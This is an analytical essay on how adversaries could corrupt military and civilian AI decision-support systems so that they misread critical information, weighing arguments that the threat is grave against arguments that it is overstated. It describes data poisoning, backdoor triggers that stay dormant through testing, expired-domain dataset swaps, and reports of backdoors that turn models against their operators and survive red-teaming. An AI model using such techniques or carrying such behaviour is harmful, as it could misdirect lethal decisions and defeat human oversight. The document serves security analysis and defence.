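# Corrupting an AI system by cyberattack so that it misreads critical information in war

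## What it means to corrupt an AI system, and what a misreading is

Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to search imagery, propose targets and brief commanders, and hospitals and other civilian services use related software to make decisions. An enemy who gets into such a system can steal from it or shut it down. A less familiar attack leaves the system running but corrupts it. Corruption means any deliberate change to an AI system's training data, its weights (the learned numbers inside it) or the data it consults that makes its outputs wrong. A misreading is a false output about a fact that matters to a decision, such as a report that a civilian aircraft is hostile. Systems also misread when no enemy has interfered, and those errors can look identical to ones an enemy caused.

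In a hypothetical case, an intruder working for one government gets into the files of a company that supplies a neighbouring country's air defence software. The intruder's government wants the neighbour to shoot down an airliner and lose foreign support. The software uses a model to classify aircraft on radar as civilian, friendly or hostile. The company trains the model further on new recordings every spring, and in March the intruder adds recordings of airliners falsely labelled as bombers. These airliners all have a feature in their radar return that few aircraft show. In April the company runs its usual tests, and the model gets 97 cases in 100 right, the same as last year, because no test recording contains the rare feature. The air force installs the model. War begins in October, and on the third night a foreign airliner with the feature strays near the front. The screen shows it as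 hostile, with high confidence, and the officer on duty has two minutes to decide whether to fire.

### How a model learns

Older military software follows rules that people wrote. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of calculating an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The same inputs always give the same answer, and anyone can read the formula. Rule-based software can also perform complex tasks. The Patriot and Aegis air defence systems, which the US military fielded in the 1980s, contained expert systems, an early rule-based form of AI. Both could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators switched that mode on.

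A learned model gets its rules from examples rather than from a programmer. Developers collect examples with the right answers attached, say a hundred thousand radar tracks that analysts have labelled. The model starts with arbitrary weights and makes a prediction about the first track. A training program compares the prediction with the label and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, then repeats the process with the next track. After enough rounds the predictions are mostly right, and the developers no longer need the examples to run the model, because the weights alone determine how it turns an input into an output.

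A toy version of the model takes three inputs for each track: closing speed (from 0 to 1), whether the aircraft is descending (0 or 1), and whether it answers with a civilian identification code (0 or 1). The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and labels the aircraft hostile if the total is above zero. Suppose training sets the weights to 2, 1 and −4. A fast airliner in level flight with the right code scores 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0 − 4 × 1 = −2.4, so the model labels it civilian. A fighter diving at full speed with no code scores 2 + 1 = 3, so it is labelled hostile.

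If the model also had a fourth input, a mark that almost no aircraft carries, with a weight of 0, an intruder could change that weight to 5. Tracks without the mark would score the same as before, but the airliner, if it carried the mark, would score 2.6 and be classified as hostile. Specialists call this a backdoor, a hidden learned behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, the trigger, is present. They use two separate measures to assess it. Clean accuracy, the share of trigger-free test cases that a model gets right, would not change here. Attack success rate, the share of trigger-bearing cases in which the model gives the output the attacker wanted, would be 100%, since even the slowest airliner in level flight would score above zero.

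The toy model makes the attack look easier than it is. Real models have millions or billions of weights, and no single weight governs a single mark, so changing one behaviour while leaving the rest alone takes work. Their size also makes tampering harder to detect. Anybody can spot the 5 among four weights, but reading through a billion would not reveal a planted one. Nadibaidze and colleagues also describe many learning systems as black boxes, in which the path from input to output is hard to follow.

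### From a model to a decision-support system

Officers usually consult AI models through a decision-support system, which is software that gathers and interprets information and proposes assessments or actions to a human decision-maker. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) describe the parts that such a system may combine. Vision models pick out tanks or aircraft in live sensor feeds. Signal models process radar, audio and intercepted communications. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, draft briefings and answer questions in plain English. The paper's main complaint is that people argue about "AI" in general when a criticism of one kind of system often does not apply to another. The complaint also applies to corruption, since an experiment that plants a backdoor in an image classifier is weak evidence about a language model that summarises reports,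 and vice versa.

A military decision-support system contains a store of information as well as models. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists six functions of such a system. The system takes in data of every kind and organises them into a knowledge base, generates information suited to each user's job, lets users build their own displays, automates some of the steps that carry out a decision, shares the knowledge base with other users, and connects directly to existing systems to avoid retyping. The data can include sensor reports, imagery, intelligence reports, orders, social media, purchased commercial data and military chat. All of this is consulted data, meaning the databases, documents and sensor feeds that a system reads while in use, as distinct from its models' training data.

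For example, a vision model marks a shape in a satellite image as a missile launcher. The system looks up the coordinates, finds no school or hospital on record there, and lists the spot as a possible target. A language model then writes a paragraph about it for a colonel to read. Once the colonel approves, the software sends the target and the order to an artillery unit, a step that the US Army's system performs automatically.

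An error that enters early in that chain passes to the later steps, and two of the six functions help it spread. Because the system shares its knowledge base, one false entry can appear in every headquarters at once, and two staffs that seem to confirm each other may both have read the same record. The military wants direct connections between systems because they eliminate typing errors, but they also remove a step where someone looked at the number.

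### Three places to corrupt, and two things that are not corruption

The intruder in the invented case used data poisoning, which means inserting or altering training data so that the model learns something false. The attacker has to wait, because poisoning has no effect until someone trains a model on the data. After that, deleting the bad recordings does not remove the falsehood from the model's weights. Wood and colleagues mention, as an advantage of learned systems, that their owners can retrain them as conditions change. But each round of retraining (further training of an existing model on new data, also called fine-tuning) gives an attacker another chance to poison the data.

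An intruder who can reach the model file can corrupt the model more directly, by changing its weights or by secretly retraining it and putting the altered copy back. This leaves the owner's training data clean, so an audit of the data would not reveal the change.

An attacker can corrupt the data a model consults without changing the model itself. If the attacker alters a set of coordinates or deletes the entry that marks a building as a clinic, a sound model will draw the wrong conclusion. An attacker could do this in the middle of a war, without waiting for the next round of training, but one correction to the data undoes it. To guard against this, a defender wants provenance, a verifiable record of where data or a model came from and who changed it.

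Camouflage and decoys differ from corruption, although writers often put them under the same heading. An inflatable tank fools an intact model much as it would fool a person with binoculars. One way to distinguish the two is to ask how a clean copy of the system, with clean data, would read the same scene. If the copy would make the same error, the enemy has only disguised the scene, but if it would get the scene right, somebody has corrupted the system. A painted mark on a truck roof, for example, may look like camouflage but be the trigger of a backdoor, and only this comparison would show which it is. The test doesn't settle every case. A false social media post, written so that a military system will collect it, both misrepresents events and changes the data the system consults. It is best counted as corruption, since the post is itself the data.

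Attacks that switch a system off don't count as corruption either. Dawn's opinion article *From battlefields to data centres* reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards struck commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, and argues that such centres are now military targets because armies run their AI on them. Such a strike can deprive an army of its software for months, but the army knows the software is gone, and staff can go back to telephones and paper maps. A corrupted system keeps running, and people go on using it.

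### The kinds of misreading

The examples below are hypothetical. Most kinds of misreading have a civilian counterpart, because the software does similar work in both settings. Mistaking a friend for a foe has no exact civilian counterpart, because hospitals and power companies don't need to identify enemies.

| Misreading | Military example | Civilian example |
|---|---|---|
| A civilian read as hostile | An air defence system reports an airliner as a bomber | An air traffic system flags an airliner with a failed radio as hijacked |
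| A friend read as a foe | A targeting system lists an allied artillery battery as an enemy one | No close counterpart |
| A real threat missed | A missile-warning system classes a launch as sunlight on cloud | A hospital triage system, which ranks patients by urgency, puts one with internal bleeding at the back of the queue |
| An attack reported that is not happening | A missile-warning system reports a salvo when nobody has launched | A public alert system sends a city to its shelters, or a power control system reports a fault that does not exist and an operator cuts off a district |
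| A wrong place or time | A targeting system gives the coordinates of the building next door, or shows last year's occupants | An air traffic display puts an aircraft several kilometres from its real position |
| A false summary | A one-page report leaves out the sentence saying that the site is a school | A summary of a patient's notes drops a drug allergy |

The rows differ in how much the attacker depends on other people's decisions. When a system reports an airliner as a bomber, somebody must still decide to fire, and the report draws attention, so a human operator might well catch the false alarm. A missed threat requires no such decision, and human checks do little against it because nothing appears on the screen to prompt one. An enemy planning a real attack would presumably value a missed threat most.

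Wrong places and times are the hardest to tell from ordinary sloppiness, because databases go out of date even when no enemy tampers with them. According to media reports, outdated intelligence was among the failings behind an American strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab in February 2026. An altered record would have looked the same as an old one to the officer reading the screen. False summaries are hard to catch because a commander reads a summary to avoid reading the documents behind it, and those documents contain the evidence that would expose the error.

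### The systems now in use

The best documented of these systems is the US military's Maven Smart System, whose main contractor is the data-analysis company Palantir. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) traces the programme behind it to a narrow experiment in searching drone footage in 2017. The system now combines sensor data, satellite imagery and intelligence about enemy troops, and users can question it in ordinary language.

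The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and, with Maven's help, hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). In the planning beforehand, Maven worked with Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Together they proposed hundreds of targets, supplied exact coordinates and ranked the targets by importance, according to *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (Anews, 2026), which relays a Washington Post report based on unnamed sources. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, later credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The figure comes from an official whose office promotes the technology, and it doesn't show how many of the readings behind those strikes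 were correct.

The system has also spread quickly. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite 20,000 active users in 2025. Harper quotes another Pentagon official, James Mazol, who put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. In March the deputy defence secretary ordered the department to make Maven a formal programme of record, which gives it a settled place in the military's plans. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems for analysing data.

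This concentration helps a defender because one platform is easier to guard than ten. But it also leaves fewer people involved and fewer independent systems whose disagreement might reveal a corruption. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that one US Army corps used Maven to do with about 20 staff the targeting work that had taken some 2,000 in the Iraq war of 2003. They present this as a triumph of efficiency, and it probably is one, but it also means that far fewer people handle the information on its way to the commander.

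Commercial language models now run inside classified military networks, but accounts differ on which ones. The Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in February over limits on how it could use Claude, and ordered the model's removal. In September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, told reporters that all the work on Maven, the military's main targeting platform, had moved to other suppliers "months ago", and that its users had switched to OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, as Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. In October the department announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, republished by MyJoyOnline, reports that several people familiar with the matter said Claude had still been in use the week before, including in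 operations against Iran, and that multiple sources described it as embedded in Maven. Perhaps Michael meant only that replacements were in place. But if the sources are right, he gave a wrong account of which model Maven was running, which a defender would need to know before checking its weights for corruption.

According to the same BBC reporting, relayed in the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*, analysts reviewed satellite and drone imagery in Maven, and the data then went to Claude and other models, which helped to identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors. The false summary in the last row of the table could occur in such a report. When an army changes suppliers and drops a model, any backdoor in that model's weights goes with it, but a false entry in the shared database stays, and the next model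 reads it.

More people use AI outside classified networks, where the stakes are mostly lower. More than 1.7 million people have used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work such as planning, logistics and administration, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*.

Israel's forces use two systems to propose targets. The Gospel proposes buildings and equipment, and Lavender proposes people, based on their contacts, communications and movements. Dawn's article repeats circulated figures that the Gospel produced 100 targets in under two weeks, where human analysts might have produced 50 in a year, and that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 men in the first six weeks of the Gaza war. It adds that internal reviews found Lavender about 90% accurate, so some 3,700 people were wrongly listed. That last number seems to be simply 10%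 of 37,000 rather than a count of known errors. If the rate is anywhere near right, a few dozen names planted by an enemy would be hard to spot among thousands of ordinary mistakes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also mention Ukraine's Delta system and Chinese experiments with decision support, but less is public about these.

### Five conditions

Five conditions must all be met for the airliner in the invented case to be shot down. First, the intruder needs access to the training data, the weights or the consulted data. Second, the change must take effect, producing the particular misreading the attacker wants in the version of the system that the air force is running that night. Third, concealment must last through testing and monitoring until then. Fourth, the officer must accept the output, believing the screen and acting on it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output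 without checking it enough, makes this more likely. With a missed threat, acceptance only means that nobody looks elsewhere. Fifth, the misreading must lead to harm. The missile has to hit, and in a hospital the patient whom the system sent to the back of the queue has to be one whom prompt treatment would have saved.

Because all five must hold, the chance that an attempt kills someone is a product:

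P(deaths) = P(access) × P(effect) × P(concealment) × P(acceptance) × P(harm)

Each factor after the first is the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier ones have. With made-up numbers, five factors of 0.5 give about 3%, and five factors of 0.9 give about 59%. Two analysts who differ moderately on every factor can therefore reach very different overall estimates. The product also describes a single attempt that depends on a single decision, but a platform that supports 340 strikes a day gives a surviving corruption many chances to affect a decision.

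The factors also affect one another. A backdoor with a very rare trigger passes tests easily, but the trigger may never appear when it would do damage. A common trigger will eventually appear, but quite possibly during testing. Shortening the officer's two minutes to one makes acceptance more likely, whether or not anyone has tampered with the system.

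## The case that this is a grave and neglected threat

Analysts who consider corruption a grave threat argue, in effect, that all five factors are high. Hershkovitz makes the case most fully in *Data Poisoning Primer* (2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, a Tel Aviv think tank. He wrote it with support from the country's cyber directorate and the defence ministry's research arm. He often uses "data poisoning" broadly, to mean tampering with training data, finished models or the reference sources that systems consult, so most of his argument applies to corruption in general.

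According to Hershkovitz, an attacker who poisons an AI system's data may not have to break into a protected system, as an ordinary hacker does, or get people to read something, as a propagandist does, because engineers collect the bad data themselves during their normal work. The attack takes far fewer resources than finding and undoing the damage.

He and like-minded writers rely on nine premises. The table labels a premise "demonstrated" if documents or experiments show it to be true, "inferred" if it follows plausibly from that evidence, and "asserted" if its holders offer little beyond stating it. The last column gives the question each premise depends on.

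| | Premise | Standing | Question it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Armed forces rely on AI systems to choose targets and brief commanders | Demonstrated | How many people could be killed, and could a war widen? |
| 2 | One corrupted public source can reach many institutions, even on classified networks | Inferred | Can an attacker reach the model or its data? |
| 3 | A system becomes more exposed as it takes in more data | Inferred | Can an attacker reach the model or its data? |
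| 4 | A small corruption can produce the misreading the attacker wants | Demonstrated in experiments, inferred for military systems | Can a small corruption produce a chosen misreading? |
| 5 | A corruption can lie dormant through peacetime tests and appear in a war | Inferred | Would testing and monitoring find the corruption? |
| 6 | People will act on the misreading | Inferred | Would people notice the misreading before acting on it? |
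| 7 | The damage will spread into civilian life | Inferred for disruption, asserted for deaths | How many people could be killed, and could a war widen? |
| 8 | Enemies will choose this kind of attack | Asserted | Is corrupting an enemy's AI worth the trouble? |
| 9 | Governments are neglecting the danger | Demonstrated for one US directive, otherwise asserted | Would testing and monitoring find the corruption? |

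Militaries clearly rely on AI. The figures for Maven are evidence of this, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that American combatant commands around the world now use decision-support systems.

### From a public web page to a classified network

Hershkovitz compares an AI system to a three-storey building. The ground floor holds the data, the labels people attach to them, and the channels through which the system looks things up. The middle floor holds the algorithm, including the training process and the weights. The top floor holds the application, where people read the outputs and act. He drew on how engineers divide software into data, processing and display, and how soldiers divide war into tactical, operational and strategic levels.

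Hershkovitz compares an AI system to a building with data on the ground floor. Damage on one floor can spread to another and look different there. In one of his examples, somebody labels pictures of enemy vehicles as civilian trucks, and the finished model then under-reports threats in drone footage. The analyst using the model sees a quiet road and cannot see the labels. Hershkovitz concentrates on data because he thinks security officials treat it as an engineering detail. His analogy does not show how often corruption spreads this way.

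He next claims that one corrupted resource can reach many institutions at once, because they share large public datasets, pre-trained models and data-processing libraries. Power companies and factories may adapt the same open-source vision model, and several government departments may use one language component to sort visa applications, emergency alerts and suspected fraud. If someone corrupted the shared part, all of them could make related errors, and no single department would see the pattern.

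He describes one attack that requires no hacking. Large image datasets often circulate as lists of web addresses, and some of the domains on those lists have expired. An attacker can buy an expired domain and put different pictures at the old addresses. Developers who download the dataset later get the substituted pictures, while the list looks unchanged.

Hershkovitz argues that an enemy can therefore influence a classified model without breaching a classified network. Defence agencies often take a model that a company trained on public data, fine-tune it and install it on their secure networks. If the public data was corrupted, the fault is already in the model's weights when the agency receives it. Researchers at the AI Now Institute gave a similar warning in 2024 (Defense One, 2024), when the US Navy's chief information officer was still advising against commercial models for operational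 use. By May 2026 the Pentagon had deals with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on its classified networks, according to *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (Patel, 2026).

Falsehoods planted on the web can influence AI models, and this is happening more often. But influencing a model is easier than controlling it. A model that has absorbed a falsehood from the web will not necessarily classify a particular airliner as hostile on a particular night.

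The evidence that small corruptions have large effects comes mainly from laboratories. In one experiment 250 planted documents were enough to put a backdoor in a language model, whatever its size, as ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* recounts. Hershkovitz offers four cases of his own:

- Users of Microsoft's Tay chatbot quickly changed its behaviour in 2016.
- Researchers showed in 2023 how an attacker could slip material into Wikipedia and the image dataset LAION before developers collected it.
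- The Russian-linked Pravda network has spread propaganda where language models may pick it up.
- In a 2018 study, researchers corrupted the data behind a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, and its recommendations changed dramatically.

None of these involved a weapon, and no patient took the altered doses. Hershkovitz also mentions the experiment in which stickers made vision models read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. The researchers he cites fooled models that nobody had tampered with, so this was camouflage, not corruption of the AI. His summary calls data poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability", but he later concedes that attacks on language models in actual use "remain largely theoretical".

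### More data, more exposure

Hershkovitz is mostly concerned with what a model learns before deployment. Bresnick and Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, give equal attention to the data a system analyses in use. Their article appeared on the legal site Lawfare in November, and Homeland Security News Wire reprinted part of it under the same title. Decision-support systems generally work better with more data, so armed forces have a reason to combine their own sensor feeds and intelligence with commercial and open-source material. Each added source makes the system more useful but also more exposed to attack. AI also makes the attack easier, because it can produce false images and forged documents in bulk.

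Suppose, for illustration, that an enemy has a 2% chance of getting false material into any one source. With 10 independent sources, the chance that at least one is corrupt is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. With 100, the chance is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If one false entry is enough to cause a misreading, every new source adds danger. But if the system accepts a report only when most of its sources agree, 100 sources are far safer than one, because the enemy would have to corrupt more than fifty of them. The premise that more sources mean more danger therefore holds for facts that rest on a single record, such as the entry that lists a building as a clinic, but not for facts that many sensors can detect.

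Bresnick and Probasco illustrate the risk of mixing sources with an incident in which American forces nearly boarded a Chinese merchant ship. An AI system with access to secret intercepts and open-source data had led analysts to believe that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. But according to Business Today's *Ghosts in the machine*, the chatbot had made the cargo up. The incident is good evidence that a false output can send armed people towards a ship, but it doesn't show that an enemy can cause such an output.

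Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US special operations, worries that enemy AI agents could in future quietly change the entries in databases from inside. He considers protecting against such attacks a key challenge, РБК-Украина's *Американские военные больше не знают, чему верить* reports.

### Waiting for a war

The most alarming part of Hershkovitz's memorandum is its warning that a backdoor could stay dormant until a war starts. Instead of a date, its trigger could be a pattern painted on the enemy's vehicles, a phrase that staff type only during a certain kind of mission, or radio interference that occurs only in combat. Since none of these occurs in peacetime, the model passes its tests year after year. Meanwhile, units copy it, adapt it and build other tools around it. The fault then appears in the first days of a war, when people depend on the system most.

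Hershkovitz argues that hidden corruption of an AI system creates a "deterrence deficit". A government deters an attack by showing that it knows about the threat and will punish the attacker, but it can't do this for corruption it hasn't found. Even after the system fails, the cause may look like drift, the ordinary loss of accuracy when conditions change, so the attacker can plausibly deny involvement.

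In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways report that in experiments, researchers have observed backdoors that turn a model against its operators. They add that such backdoors can survive standard safety measures, including red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into misbehaving. The idea of a backdoor that activates in war is an extrapolation from those results. For such a backdoor to work, the attacker would have to know in peacetime what the war will look like to the enemy's sensors, and the backdoor would have to survive every later round of retraining.

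The published case is weakest in its claim that enemies will actually do this. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American advocacy group ARI, states flatly that adversaries "will actively exploit" military AI, with data poisoning first among the methods. Small Wars Journal (2026) argues by analogy with Sandworm, the Russian hacking group that attacked Ukraine's power grid. It says the group corrupted the information that operators relied on, so that they made wrong decisions, and that poisoning an AI would work identically. The comparison is poor because in the best-known of those attacks, in December 2015, the intruders took over the operators' computers and opened the circuit breakers themselves.

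The Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026*, from the US Military Academy at West Point, explains why poisoning an AI system attracts states. The poisoning happens long before anyone uses the system, so unlike ordinary sabotage it has no immediate visible effect. This gives states a motive, but it doesn't show that any of them has done it.

### The officer's sources

Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the system shapes a decision before a person sees it, which weakens the usual reassurance that a person still decides. In their invented example, a decision-support system gives an analyst a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level and an estimate of the harm to civilians nearby. After the analyst picks one, the target prepares to move, and the system offers a new plan using only the forces already in position, whose bomb has a larger blast radius. An officer, a commander and a military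 lawyer weigh the extra risk to civilians against the risk that the target escapes.

All three use judgement, but they are judging figures from the system. An attacker who made the system leave a clinic out of its estimate wouldn't need to deceive anyone about the target. The memo warns of automation bias, and adds that people who defer to the software for long enough may lose the skill to work without it.

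Hershkovitz adds that even a careful check could fail, because analysts and models draw on the same public sources, including Wikipedia and scientific papers. An officer who doubts the AI's output and looks it up may find the same page that misled the model, and take the agreement as confirmation. It is unclear how often this would happen, but it seems much more plausible for a building's use or a militia's background than for an aircraft on radar.

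He also argues that an attack can help the enemy without causing any misreading. If commanders merely suspect that a system is corrupt, they may slow down, overrule it or stop using it, which gives the enemy time. This suspicion does real military harm, but it probably doesn't cause more wrongful deaths, since a suspicious officer checks more.

### Spread into civilian life

An attack meant only to fool a targeting system can also corrupt the data that the system shares with banks, shippers and hospitals. Bresnick and Probasco warn of economic losses, civilian harm and possibly escalation. False satellite navigation signals already have effects of this kind. Newsinfo's *Суда внезапно оказались под подозрением* reports figures from Alex Fielding, who runs the company Privateer. Interference affected about 400 ships a month in 2025 and nearly 1,100 by the start of the 2026 war with Iran, partly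 because armies were trying to throw off drones and missiles. In one case, a tanker's reported position jumped from Fujairah, in the United Arab Emirates, to Iran's Kharg Island. Banks suspected it of breaking sanctions and froze its payments for 45 days, although it had never gone there. The numbers are one executive's claims, and the harm described was financial.

The argument for graver harm relies on scenarios. Hershkovitz describes a power grid that under-prepares for a heat wave because someone altered its demand forecasts, and a disease-monitoring system that misses a real outbreak. He thinks catalogues of objects in orbit are especially exposed because nobody can check them against the ground truth. That seems too strong, since several governments, private companies and amateur astronomers track satellites independently. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) raises the related concern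 that armies now keep data and models in commercial clouds that civilians also use, which makes civilian harm harder to contain. The paper is about physical strikes on data centres, so applying its concern to corrupted AI systems is again an inference.

The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* makes a more measured version of this case. It argues that military AI's vulnerabilities are not new in kind compared with existing cyber risks, but that the consequences differ once an alliance depends on these systems to see and decide. On this view, the gravity of the threat depends on how many decisions depend on the software, and it matters little whether poisoning is a novel weapon.

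### The charge of neglect

The clearest evidence of neglect is a gap in American policy. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, covers fully and partly autonomous weapons but, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out, not decision-support systems. They attribute this omission to the assumption that such systems leave human judgement intact. They want the Pentagon to extend the directive and make a named person accountable for each engagement in which AI generates targets. They also call for purchasing standards that require resistance to manipulation, research into defences, and training for operators and commanders in how the systems fail.

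Their complaint also covers models that, without any enemy interference, pursue the wrong goal or tell officers what they want to hear. Beyond the directive, the charge of neglect rests mostly on impressions. Hershkovitz says national security discussions largely overlook the data layer, and RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026) finds that little attention has gone to how attacks on AI could unsettle relations between rival powers. Yet the British foreign ministry paid for the RAND study, Israeli security bodies backed Hershkovitz's, and US law already requires a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. Officials are evidently aware of the threat, but the rules for software that proposes targets do not yet adequately address it.

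## The case that the threat is overstated

Sceptics accept that an enemy could corrupt a military AI system. They doubt that such attacks would succeed often outside a laboratory, require defences that armies don't already have, or cause as many deaths as ordinary mistakes.

### Attacks that fail outdoors

The most detailed sceptical work is *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), from the American research organisation RAND. It examines inputs crafted to fool a trained model, such as a plastic turtle that researchers printed with a pattern that made a vision model label it a rifle. Academics published thousands of papers on such attacks between 2013 and 2020, and the Office of the Secretary of Defense paid RAND to find out how many of the attacks would matter in a war.

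In one hypothetical scenario, one side hides a valuable object while the other searches for it with cameras, radar imagery and intercepted communications. AI sorts through the feeds because people have time for only a small part of them, and a person reviews whatever the AI flags.

The researchers tested how much an attacker must know about a model by attacking a simple image classifier that got 73% of ordinary pictures right. An attacker with an exact copy of the model cut its accuracy to 8%. An attacker who knew neither its design nor its training data had to build a stand-in model and hope that whatever fooled the stand-in would fool the real one. That cut accuracy to 18%. The difference of only ten percentage points is in tension with the study's headline finding that these attacks have "high knowledge requirements". The researchers suggest that the pictures were so alike that a good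 stand-in was unusually easy to build.

An outdoor test gave Zhang and colleagues stronger evidence for their case. They filmed a Jeep from a drone, with and without printed patterns called patches, which they had designed using full knowledge of the three models under attack. When they added the patches digitally to stored images, detection fell almost to zero. On the real Jeep, the patches confused the models at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet, because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. They estimate that a patch would have to be at least as big as a football field to work at the distances at which surveillance aircraft fly.

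Even a patch that worked 99% of the time would not hide a moving vehicle. A camera taking 30 frames a second would still detect the vehicle correctly about once every 3.3 seconds (30 × 0.01 = 0.3 times a second), which is enough for software to track it.

The team's radar and voice tests, mostly simulations, compared sophisticated attacks with crude ones. The radar score, out of 100, measures how well a model finds and names vehicles. The voice figures are the share of speakers a model identified correctly.

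| Attack | What the attacker needs | Result | Drawback for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal reflector on a vehicle, against radar | A cheap reflector a foot wide | Score fell from 57 to 32 | Retraining brought the score back to 56, and the bright spot attracts attention |
| Calculated noise that people can't hear, against voice recognition | An exact copy of a speech model and a way to deliver the file digitally | 82% fell to 70% | Recording and radio noise ruined the effect |
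| Ordinary static | A noisy recording | 82% fell to 56% | Too much static also defeats the intended listener |
| Lower sampling rate (fewer sound measurements per second) | A change of recording settings | 82% fell to 32% | The defender can train a model on many sampling rates |
| Lower volume | A quieter signal | 82% fell to 75% | Weak unless combined with static |

Changing a recording setting did far more damage than the calculated noise, and lowering the sampling rate by only 10% hurt the model without a human listener noticing. An enemy who can do that has little reason to hire machine-learning specialists. Similarly, transmitters that put false echoes into a radar image could deceive human analysts too, so an enemy who owned them would gain nothing by targeting only the AI. The team left decoys for later work, so its conclusion that older methods are often cheaper and better applies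 only to concealment.

### How far this applies to corruption

All of these attacks are forms of camouflage and don't corrupt the model, since a clean copy would make the same mistakes. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, likewise separates data poisoning from evasion, the usual name for fooling a finished model. Zhang and colleagues also left out false alarms and attacks delivered through a computer network. They reasoned that an enemy inside the network could launch "more-destructive attacks" anyway.

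Some of the doubts about adversarial patches also apply to backdoors. If a backdoor's trigger is a mark on a truck roof, a camera at 25,000 feet has to be able to see it. A backdoor in the vision model does not affect the radar. Any planner choosing a weapon would also compare the cost of a poisoning operation with the price of a smoke screen.

But a poisoner teaches the model to respond to a cue he has chosen, which can be large and simple, so he doesn't have to work out which odd pattern will fool somebody else's model. The 3.3-second calculation also fails. It assumes, as the researchers say in a note, that errors in different frames are unrelated, whereas a backdoor might respond in nearly every frame where the trigger is visible. If the attacker changes a database entry instead, distance and camera angle don't matter.

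An attack has to keep succeeding to hide a vehicle, but it may need to succeed only for a moment to raise a false alarm. An attack that worked in one frame out of a hundred would be useless for hiding but would still produce a false detection every few seconds. Good tracking software would discard most of these, and in RAND's scenario a person reviews every detection, so the study gives no reason to think that false alarms are easy to cause, though it doesn't rule that out.

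Those who take the threat seriously object most to the exclusion of networks. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) grants that academic attacks may fail in real conditions, but says that hacking the AI part of a system is often more practical than fooling it with mathematics if the attacker has access. RAND's point about more destructive options is also weaker when the attacker wants the system to misread information, because a destroyed system cannot mislead anyone.

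The study is also old for this subject, since the team finished its research in August 2021 and tested no language models of the kind Maven now uses. Weather and altitude protect a vision model from a painted pattern, but a document planted for a language model reaches it unaltered. Audio attacks were already improving in 2021. One newer method, which needed only the ability to send queries to the model, succeeded 70–100% of the time when played through the air, though in quiet rooms with the speaker beside the microphone. The researchers wrote that the risk could grow. Their results are good evidence against the idea that a sticker can hide a tank from a drone, but much weaker evidence on whether an intruder can corrupt the records used to build a target list.

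### Old vulnerabilities with larger consequences

Dominika Kunertova argues in a March 2026 Atlantic Council report, written with funding from NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, that military AI's weaknesses are not a new kind of problem. To poison a training set, an enemy must first find out which dataset matters, locate it and gain access to it. Spies and hackers have long done this kind of work, and security staff have long tried to stop them.

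In Kunertova's interviews and workshop, experts named the attacks on military AI they thought most likely: blinding the sensors on surveillance aircraft and satellites, spreading misinformation to confuse the algorithms, cutting undersea cables, and spying inside suppliers' laboratories. Planting false information where a system will collect it counts as corruption, but the experts did not list secretly poisoning a training set. They also considered people the most vulnerable part of an AI system, ahead of data and algorithms, because people fall for fraudulent emails and trust machines too readily.

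Many of the remedies for these weaknesses are old too. Kunertova wants armies to vet the data entering decision-support systems, keep training separate from operational use, limit how many people can reach a model's parameters, and rehearse with backup systems. In the future she considers most plausible, "disciplined cyber hygiene" and a reliable power supply keep the risks manageable. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, likewise calls strong cyber defence the first line against many, "probably most", adversarial attacks, but warns that the Air Force cannot test for everything.

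Kunertova is only partly sceptical of the threat, since she expects the consequences to grow as commanders depend more on AI, and warns that tampering is hard to tell from a malfunction. Her evidence is expert opinion, gathered through interviews, one closed workshop and scenario-writing, with no test attacks on a system.

Hershkovitz, despite his alarm, concedes that AI attacks are less new than other writers have long claimed. Harvard's Belfer Center, for example, said in a 2019 report that physical objects could now be used for cyberattacks "for the first time", citing tape on a stop sign. Hershkovitz points out that people were manipulating shared information long before chatbots, through ideological editing of Wikipedia, tricks to climb search rankings, and coordinated posting to fake a consensus.

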